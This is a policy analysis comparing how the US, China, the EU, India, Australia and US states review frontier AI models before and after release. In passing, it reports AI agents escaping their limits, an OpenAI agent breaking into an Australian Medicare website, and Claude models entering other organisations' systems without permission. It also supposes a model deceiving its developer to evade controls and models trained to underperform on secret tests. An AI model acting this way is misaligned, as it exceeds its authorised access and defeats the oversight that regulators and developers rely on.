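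It is also unclear who decides. Under the order, the NSA director determines the cyber threshold, but the leaked terms involve various officials. Developers have been sending their customer lists to the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House. A company that disagreed with a decision might not know whom to approach, and no known term provides for an appeal. De Mooy wants developers to receive the decision and the evidence in writing, redacted only where national security requires it, and to be able to appeal to a different authority.

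Customers have even less information. De Mooy wrote in August that roughly 100 organisations had early access and that nobody had published the criteria for joining them. A hospital or bank would not know whether it could apply or what to put in its application.

The main uncertainty for allied governments is whether they can get models or test results. Conner asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with them, and Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before release, and OpenAI says it also submitted the model to the American review, so taking part in that review evidently does not rule out a British test. It is unknown whether the American government shares its results with the British government.

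### Secret tests and secret rules

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told the Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

The case for secret tests is strong, and not only because published tests could instruct attackers. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail those tasks and stay below the threshold, even though the model could still do similar ones. Even if nobody cheats, published questions can end up in training data and make a model look more capable than it is.

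Secret rules are harder to defend, but there are arguments for them. The Daily Signal reports two: national security and the framework's continuing evolution. Officials who expect to learn from the first few reviews may not want companies to plan around rules that will soon change. *View* argues that the real use of the process is to give the government a head start on what new models can do in cyberattack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. A published list of the organisations that have an unreleased model would also show foreign spies where to look for it.

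These are good reasons to withhold what the tests found and who has the model, but not the maximum length of a review, the name of the office that decides or the way to appeal, because none of that would help an attacker. The administration could deal with changing rules by publishing a provisional version and revising it.

Export controls show that the government can disclose which products its rules cover without disclosing how it assesses them. De Mooy notes that it has for decades published thresholds for encryption and computer hardware while keeping its assessment methods classified. A company could compare its encryption key length or chip performance with the published threshold to find out whether the rules covered its product.

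*View* acknowledges that there are no secret methods for approving medicines or testing car safety. It explains the difference by comparing AI with aviation in the 1920s, when safety rules lagged behind the aircraft, and suggests that the government has little worth hiding so far. If so, publishing the seven pages would do the government little harm.

Secrecy may also discourage developers from taking part. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports fears that companies left out of the briefing will not volunteer for a review they know too little about. Officials nevertheless told the invited companies that they planned to promote the framework at a public event later in August.

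### Releases since August

The clearest known case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began rolling out on 3 September. Sam Altman said the company had submitted the model for review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. This is the developer's account, and the White House did not respond to CBS News' requests for comment. In the quoted remarks, Altman did not say how long officials had the model, what they found or whether they asked for changes. Neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results or disclose that a review took place.

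In the October letter, the government listed 28 records, dated from 25 June to 17 September, which Bot Mutiny describes as messages telling developers which trusted partners it had cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials were therefore still sending such messages two weeks after Astra's rollout began, although the published description does not name the models. If the description is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with the White House's statement in July that companies alone decide the scope of a release.

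The earliest message is about five weeks older than the framework. It dates from the day before OpenAI opened its preview of GPT-5.6 and the Commerce Department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. The framework therefore seems to have put into writing a practice that officials had already begun.

It is unclear whether Google's Gemini 4 Argon, announced on 30 September with restricted access, went through the process. Forlini reports that Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it in July, so a review of Argon would not be surprising. The restricted access is weak evidence of a review, because developers also limit access on their own initiative, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April.

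### The fight over the text

Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, requested a copy of the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and called such final agency decisions "textbook public records". *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework.

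Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, filed its own request on 7 August and sued on 1 September. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group wants to know what the framework contains, which companies take part, and what legal authority the government is relying on. The defendants are the Commerce and Treasury departments and the same two White House offices that had asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

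The first release, in September, was 132 pages long and almost entirely redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in it beyond the names of two White House technology officials who took part in the discussions. The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. The government refused that request on 30 October and withheld all 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal.

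The government gave three grounds for withholding the framework itself. The first is the national security exemption, which applies only to classified records. This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless the administration has since classified the text or the official was being imprecise. The second is a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. The third covers internal deliberations, legal advice and communications with the president. The protection for deliberations normally applies to drafts and advice, but the administration has described this framework as complete. The protection for presidential communications can extend further.

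The government has a better argument for withholding the names of trusted partners. It says the names come from customer lists that companies supplied in confidence, and a customer list is an ordinary trade secret. That argument does not cover the criteria for choosing partners, which officials could publish without naming anyone.

The government identified only one record on legal authority, a draft of the executive order dated 24 May, three days after Trump called off the first signing. It withheld that draft too. The lack of other records suggests that the framework has no legal basis beyond the order and the companies' consent, but an agency that Protect Democracy did not sue, such as the Justice Department or the NSA, may have a fuller legal opinion.

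As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal. Congress may have more success than the lawsuit. Democrats won both houses in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to industry. From January, those committees will be able to subpoena the framework's text.

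### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump set up a task force to coordinate AI policy and recommend how the government should oversee the technology. He named it the Super Intelligence Force, after his administration's new term for AI, and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. It has 120 days to report, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), so its report is due by about 1 February 2027.

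The report is to cover standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The task force will also consider whether developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. At its first meeting, in mid-October, it commissioned a study of AI risks, including threats to critical infrastructure and biosecurity, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). David Sacks, who had lobbied against the first version of the June order, leads the council of advisers doing the study.

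Clayton has talked mostly about what should happen after an AI system causes harm. He wants companies to report incidents promptly and has told them, "If your product does that, you are responsible." He also wants to make sure they keep the voluntary commitments their executives made at the White House in late September. It is unclear from his reported remarks whether the task force will take over the reviews, rewrite the August framework or leave it alone. According to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, he has warned that open-source models can be used for "nefarious" purposes once released, so the exemption for open-weight models may come up again.

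Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, so his appointment keeps AI policy close to them. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had argued in August that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). She later objected that the task force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Clayton expects AI governance to develop through dialogue and points to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk. But Congress gave both bodies their powers by statute, and both publish the rules companies must follow.

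## Approval in China, notification in the European Union, and plans elsewhere

The Trump administration has withheld its tests for frontier models and the names of the organisations it clears to use them. China publishes its test requirements and a list of the services that have completed its process, although it tests for very different dangers. The European Union lets developers release models without approval, but since August 2026 it has been able to order a model's withdrawal from the market. India demanded government permission for some models in March 2024 but dropped the demand two weeks later. Australia announced plans for compulsory safety duties in November 2026.

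### Filing before launch in China

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and several ministries issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Measures cover services that provide generated text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. A company that uses a model only internally does not have to follow them.

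An earlier draft would have required every provider to apply to the CAC for a security assessment before offering its service to the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023). Article 17 of the final text requires an assessment only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", which roughly means services that could influence what large numbers of people think or do. The phrase is vague, but it very likely covers any popular chatbot.

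The provider assesses its own service and submits the report when it files, according to the 2024 document on which the current national standard builds (translated in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*). Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing" in which the provider must file the algorithm with the central CAC and the generative service with the CAC's provincial office.

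The CAC publishes the names of the services that complete the process. Once a service is live, its provider must prominently display the model's name and filing number, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. A company that builds an app on somebody else's filed model only has to register the app with the local office.

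The list had 346 services at the end of March 2025, including DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot (China Daily, *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China*, 2025). By the end of the year it had 748, of which 446 had completed their filing that year (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). The total reached 796 by 28 February 2026, along with 481 registered apps. In May the CAC announced another 72 services and 49 apps for March and April (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*). That makes about 868 services and 530 apps by the end of April 2026.

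Filing is in substance mandatory approval, because a service covered by Article 17 cannot lawfully open to the public without it. Customers can check the published lists to confirm that a service has official clearance. The lists include only successful applicants, so they do not show how many failed or why.

### What the Chinese tests measure

The tests are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended, not compulsory. But one of its stated purposes is to support filing, so a provider that ignored the standard would presumably have trouble getting onto the list.

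Testing starts with the training data. A provider must take samples from each source and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It samples the data again after collecting it. It also needs a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, which it updates weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which it updates monthly. The main pass marks are:

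| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| People check the filtered training data | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Software checks the filtered training data | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| People check the model's answers | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Software checks the model's answers | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
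| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Only the 90% mark for answers and the 5% limit for data sources are in the standard's main text. The other figures come from an appendix labelled "for reference". CSET questions how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they release new models.

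A model can give unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 test questions and still pass. That limit applies to the model's answers before any filter has blocked or changed them, so the test is stricter than it looks. UK AISI similarly turns off safety classifiers in some of its tests.

The standard also limits excessive refusals. The questions a model should answer cover topics such as China's political system, history, beliefs and "heroic martyrs", so a developer cannot pass by having its model refuse everything political. The American arrangements have no known limit like this, even though Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 both reached the public with safeguards that block some harmless requests.

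An answer is unacceptable if it contains any of 31 listed risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to subvert the state, harming the national image and spreading false information. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers, which matter mainly in services such as those providing medical or financial information.

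None of the 31 items covers a model's ability to break into computer networks, help someone make a pathogen or escape human control. The items on terrorism, violence and other illegal content would presumably catch some dangerous answers. But the tester checks whether an answer contains forbidden content, not how much the model could help a skilled attacker. A model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview could get a perfect score if its answers on politics, discrimination and the other listed topics were acceptable.

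The standard does require providers to look for backdoors in the model and for flaws in the software they used to build it. Those checks protect the service from attackers, but not the people someone might use the service to attack. China could not fix this just by adding cyberattacks as a 32nd risk with the same pass mark, because an attacker can ask the same question many times and needs only one working exploit.

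These tests have some advantages over the American ones. Developers know the pass marks in advance, and the standard is meant for regulators and outside evaluators too, so officials can repeat a provider's tests. Several of the companies that have to pass, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu, helped draft the standard. Their involvement probably made the tests more practical, but it also gave them a chance to keep the tests easy.

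The standard requires the provider to have a procedure for reassessing the service after an important update. This addresses the problem of models changing after they are tested, but the provider does the reassessment itself.

### Notification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has a category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", those with abilities advanced enough to cause large-scale harm. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the main threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. Developers plan their computing well ahead, so the notice may arrive before training ends.

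The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. This system is close to the published screen that De Mooy wants in the United States.

Developers in this category must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect their models from cyberattack. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that publishing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer. The European rules are therefore broader than the American framework, which reportedly excludes open-weight models.

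Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Independent experts wrote it, and the EU published it in July 2025. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral.

The Code's chapter on safety and security covers four main dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Before putting a model on the market, the developer writes down the level of risk it will accept and tests the model against it, usually with help from independent evaluators. It should go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. It also sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report explaining that judgement. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but in some cases the developer can send an interim version by then and the full one up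 to 15 business days later.

In the European Union, a developer may submit the report on the day it releases the model and does not have to wait for officials to read it, so the system is not prior approval. The developer decides whether its own tests justify a launch, and the Commission can dispute that decision afterward.

### What the Commission can do after a launch

The duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The AI Office can now request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

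The Commission can also restrict access to a model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes a power to evaluate models before release. The Commission may well be able to examine a model early, since the developer's duties cover the model's whole life, including the period before release. But the Act does not require a developer to delay its launch until an evaluation is finished, so an early evaluation is closer to British testing than to Chinese filing.

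The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent developers formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August and describes two sets. One went to companies that the Commission has not named and asked about security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data.

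Other accounts differ on the details. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. Arab 48 reports that in October the Commission was reviewing safety and security answers from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, so the outlet may have combined the two groups. A request is not in itself an accusation of breaking the law. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can move on to evaluating the model.

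On 11 September, after the incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped their limits, a journalist asked whether the Act gave the Commission any means to respond. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Cornelißen notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall over specific incidents. None of these accounts reports that the Commission has since fined a developer or taken a model off the market.

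The Commission may not yet be ready to judge a difficult case by itself. In September it was still building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). A panel of 60 independent experts supports it, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is its lead scientific adviser (Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*). The panel can help the Commission interpret a developer's evidence, but the Commission would still need a laboratory to repeat the tests.

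A withdrawal under the AI Act could hurt a developer as much as the American order against Fable 5 hurt Anthropic, but the developer would have better protection. The Act specifies what the Commission may demand, allows for a structured dialogue before the Commission acts, and lets it accept a developer's commitments and make them binding. Anthropic reached a similar bargain with the Commerce Department, but had to negotiate without published rules while its models were offline. A developer can also challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, although a ruling could easily come after the model has lost its commercial value.

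### India's two-week permission rule

India briefly asked for something closer to the Chinese system. On 1 March 2024, its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent online platforms an advisory about AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. Platforms needed the "explicit permission of the Government of India" to offer such models to Indian users. They also had to label the models' output as possibly unreliable and report on their compliance within 15 days.

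The advisory followed a row over how Google's Gemini had answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a minister in the department, had accused Google of breaking Indian law. As in China, the government's immediate worry therefore seems to have been the content of chatbots' answers more than their capabilities.

The advisory did not make clear who had to ask for permission, because every large language model makes mistakes and so could be called "unreliable". It also did not say how the ministry would judge an application or how long a decision would take. After protests from start-ups and investors, Chandrasekhar said on 4 March that the permission requirement was for large platforms and would not apply to start-ups, although the advisory contained no such exemption.

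On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory. It dropped the permission rule, which had lasted 14 days, and the 15-day report, but still told platforms to label unreliable models and warn users about them.

The advisory's legal force was doubtful from the start, because the ministry based it on existing duties of online platforms under India's information technology rules, which do not mention a permit for AI models. A large company might have complied anyway to avoid a quarrel with the government, much as OpenAI did when the White House asked it to hold back GPT-5.6. Unlike the White House, India put its request in writing, so everyone could see what was wrong with it and the ministry soon had to respond.

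### Australia's plan of November 2026

A security breach made Australia's plan more urgent. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a government website with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

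In 2025 the Australian government abandoned plans for an AI Act and relied on existing laws and voluntary standards. But in July 2026 Albanese promised to put national AI standards into law, mostly on data centres, energy and copyright, as Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot* reports.

On 10 November he and three ministers said the law would also impose safety and security duties on frontier AI companies. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six:

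- keep models secure throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would assess the models. The government has also agreed to consider criminal penalties. One option is to make it an offence for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm that its model causes (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

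Albanese described Australia as a "first mover", although the EU could already enforce many of the same duties. Australia has no draft law yet. The government has not settled which companies are frontier developers, what counts as a serious risk, how soon "rapidly" means or how large the penalties would be. In July it expected to introduce the law in early 2027, but the November announcement gave no start date for the duties.

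It is also unclear whether the independent evaluation must happen before release and what happens to a model that does badly. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* quotes the ministers as saying the protections would apply to all frontier companies "that wish to operate in Australia". The plan would amount to mandatory approval if a company could not offer a model until the evaluators were satisfied, but it would be closer to the European one if the regulator could only fine a company that refused to be evaluated.

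A parliamentary committee's final report, summarised in Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), has since called for evaluators to work inside AI companies with "employee-like access" to their systems. Companies that train their models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. Australia would then not have to inspect every foreign laboratory separately, and could use British results when its own institute lacked the staff. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where the qualified people will come from.

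In its October letter to Albanese, the committee also proposed that companies give the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, early access to their frontier models as a condition of training them in Australia, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. This would resemble the 30 days of access in the American order of June 2026, except that companies that refused could not train in Australia. They could train elsewhere, though, and Australia is trying to attract them.

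### Who decides, on what criteria, when, and with what appeal

| | Who decides on a launch | Criteria | When officials act | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | The CAC and its provincial offices | Published, mostly about content | Before the public launch | None in the Interim Measures |
| European Union | The developer, though the Commission can intervene | Published, in the AI Act and the Code of Practice | Notice may come before launch; enforcement usually comes after | EU courts |
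| India, 1–15 March 2024 | The technology ministry | None beyond "unreliable" or under test | Before release | None stated |
| Australia, as planned | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided for evaluations | Undecided |

China approved 446 services in 2025 alone, which weakens the claim that mandatory approval must halt an AI industry. But the CAC can handle that many partly because providers test their own services with short questions. Testing for dangerous capabilities is much slower, as UK AISI's day-long cyber runs showed. A government that wanted to require approval because of those capabilities would have to limit it to a few of the most powerful models, roughly as the EU's threshold does for notification.

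The European system does better on legal authority, published criteria and appeal. A legislature passed the AI Act after long public debate, whereas ministries issued the Chinese and Indian rules. The European system's weakness is that people could use a dangerous model for weeks before the Commission acts. That risk may be acceptable with a hosted model if the developer reports incidents promptly, but OpenAI took three months to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

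The risk is much greater with open weights, because nobody can recall them once they are published. The EU applies its safety duties to the developers of such models but does not make them wait for an official to check the results. China's Measures apply to public services, so a company that only published a model's weights might not have to file, although anyone who used them to run a public chatbot in China would. The Chinese standard would not have required a test of hacking skills before the release of the Chinese open models that UK AISI later examined.

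## The White House Accord, state laws and bills in Congress

A government can let developers test their own models and decide whether to release them, and still demand evidence that the models are safe. The main way is to have developers disclose their safety practices and let independent private auditors check them. California, New York and Illinois have built frameworks on disclosure, and in September 2026 six companies promised President Trump they would hire auditors.

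### What six companies promised

On 29 September Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has one page of text and one of signatures. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. Microsoft already had a testing agreement with CAISI, so the missing signature does not mean that it rejects outside scrutiny.

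The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company is to set up four layers of control:

- It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
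- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the monitoring works.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company acts on them.

The clause about hacking was clearly a response to earlier incidents. By then, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

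The Accord is broader than the June executive order. It covers biological and chemical dangers as well as cyber capabilities, and its controls start during training. An auditor with good access could therefore discover dangerous behaviour months before a government reviewer saw the model.

Nobody can enforce the Accord. It imposes no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and creates no government certificate, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

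The Accord's published text does not withdraw the White House's June order or the framework completed in August. A company that signs the Accord can also be subject to these earlier measures, with officials reviewing its new models and a private auditor checking its controls. The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks the White House "apparently went in the other direction" from the June order (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)), which is right about the administration's tone.

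### The deadlines set in December

Trump's Super Intelligence Force formally adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Its members met the six companies on 3 December to agree on dates. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House's statement on the meeting. Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls", and each "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

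The companies also agreed to make an announcement about their technical controls by the end of December. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, has a longer quotation that describes this as "a roadmap and timeline for implementing" the controls. If the quotation is accurate, a company can meet the December deadline with a plan, and the White House has set no common date by which the controls must work.

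The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so an auditor hired on time may have no agreed standards to audit against for its first few weeks. It could use that time to help write them, which would bring in expertise, but it would later be auditing against rules it had helped to write.

The White House's wording also changes the auditor's job. In the Accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", while in the December statement it is there "to monitor model safety". A company's controls could work as designed and still miss a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test for. An auditor who assessed only the controls could therefore approve them without judging whether the model was safe to release.

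### What the states require before and after a release

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in President Biden's 2023 order. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

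SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report on a new frontier model before or when it deploys the model. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments in the report and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to use outside evaluators, so a large developer could disclose that nobody outside the company had tested the model and release it the same day.

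After the launch, developers must still report any critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which the June order does not cover. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, this maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with at least 3% under the EU's AI Act.

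Most kinds of "critical safety incident" under SB 53 involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics website would probably not have counted, unless the OpenAI agent had also deceived the company to get around its controls in a way that clearly raised the risk of a catastrophe. A developer could therefore comply with the law without disclosing the kind of incident that most worried governments in 2026.

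*Trust but Verify*, a report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the general design. It argues that AI changes so fast that acting early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may expose people to serious harm. A disclosure law gives governments evidence for better rules later. The report calls SB 53 a first step and says California still needs stronger outside assessment of models and enough information about serious incidents. This argument is a good reason to begin with disclosure, but the approach works only if the state can check what companies disclose, and SB 53 does not require the state to test models.

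New York came closer to restricting releases. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in 2025 would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would not have needed the state's permission to deploy a model, so they would have made the first judgement about that risk themselves. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and the amended version drops the ban and follows SB 53 closely. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and an office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

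Illinois's SB 315 takes a similar approach. Ziosi and colleagues describe the Illinois and New York frameworks as inspired by SB 53, under which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them.

Another Californian proposal, SB 813, relies on private auditors instead. Under the version Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, the state attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI models. A developer could release a model without a certificate, but having one would help it defend against lawsuits over injury or property damage. Having the state approve auditors rather than models might be a sensible use of limited public expertise, but lenient certification could leave injured people worse off than having no scheme.

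None of these measures requires a developer to get a state's consent before releasing a model. SB 53 comes closest because it requires a transparency report, but a developer meets that requirement by publishing the report, even if officials object to what it says.

### Congress after the November elections

One federal bill would go much further. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025, a year before the Accord. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over information that could include the model's code, training data and weights. A developer that did not comply could not deploy its model, and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day if it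 deployed the model anyway.

The bill as introduced requires a developer to cooperate with the evaluation but does not require its model to pass, so it is weaker than mandatory approval. In practice the difference could shrink, because officials who disliked a result could keep asking for more information, and launching before they finished would be a large financial risk for the developer. The bill would also require the department to plan permanent federal oversight, which could lead to mandatory approval.

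The bill has not become law and will expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it and the president signs it first. Its sponsors could reintroduce it in the next Congress, which will have a very different makeup. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November, according to Lau and colleagues. An NBC exit poll found that more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Because the question combined the two issues, the poll did not measure how many of those voters want the government to review models.

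The Democrats' majorities are too small to override a veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. They would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. To pass a bill in the first place, they would usually need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Hawley's support suggests that finding four is possible, but finding 11 would be hard.

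Trump has resisted new safety rules, so he would probably veto a bill that let officials hold back a model. An audit requirement might have a better chance. The Accord that he signed includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", so rejecting a bill that did only that would be a little awkward for him. Supporters could also attach AI rules to a bill that the president needs, just as members of both parties were trying in November to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill.

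Lawmakers are already working on narrower ideas. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. It would override state AI laws only where they are less strict, so California could still set stricter rules than the federal government. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not yet agreed to the changes.

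More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The caucus plans to help write bills and to assess the causes of AI incidents for Congress. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

A presidential veto cannot block state laws. Democrats took six more governorships in November, for a total of 30, and won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Many of their candidates campaigned on data centres and digital surveillance, however, so it is uncertain how many of these states will act on frontier models.

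### Who pays the auditor

The companies hire their own auditors under the December timetable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government appoints no auditor and that there is no single testing method. National Law Review notes that banks and public companies also rely on independent audits. Those financial audits work well enough for investors to depend on them, but they are backed by a good deal of law.

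The United States strengthened that law after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about as much from consulting for the company as from auditing it. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 made independent directors responsible for hiring a public company's auditor, banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and created a public board to inspect audit firms. The Accord includes independent directors, but it has no such ban on consulting and no public board to inspect auditors. It gives the board committee the auditor's reports but doesn't make the committee responsible for choosing the auditor.

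AI auditors may be even more dependent on their clients than accountants are. There are only six signatories, so an evaluator that lost one as a client could lose a large part of its income. The pool of qualified people is also small. After working on *Trust but Verify*, one writer moved to Anthropic, another to California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser to OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but someone auditing a laboratory may well hope to work there one day.

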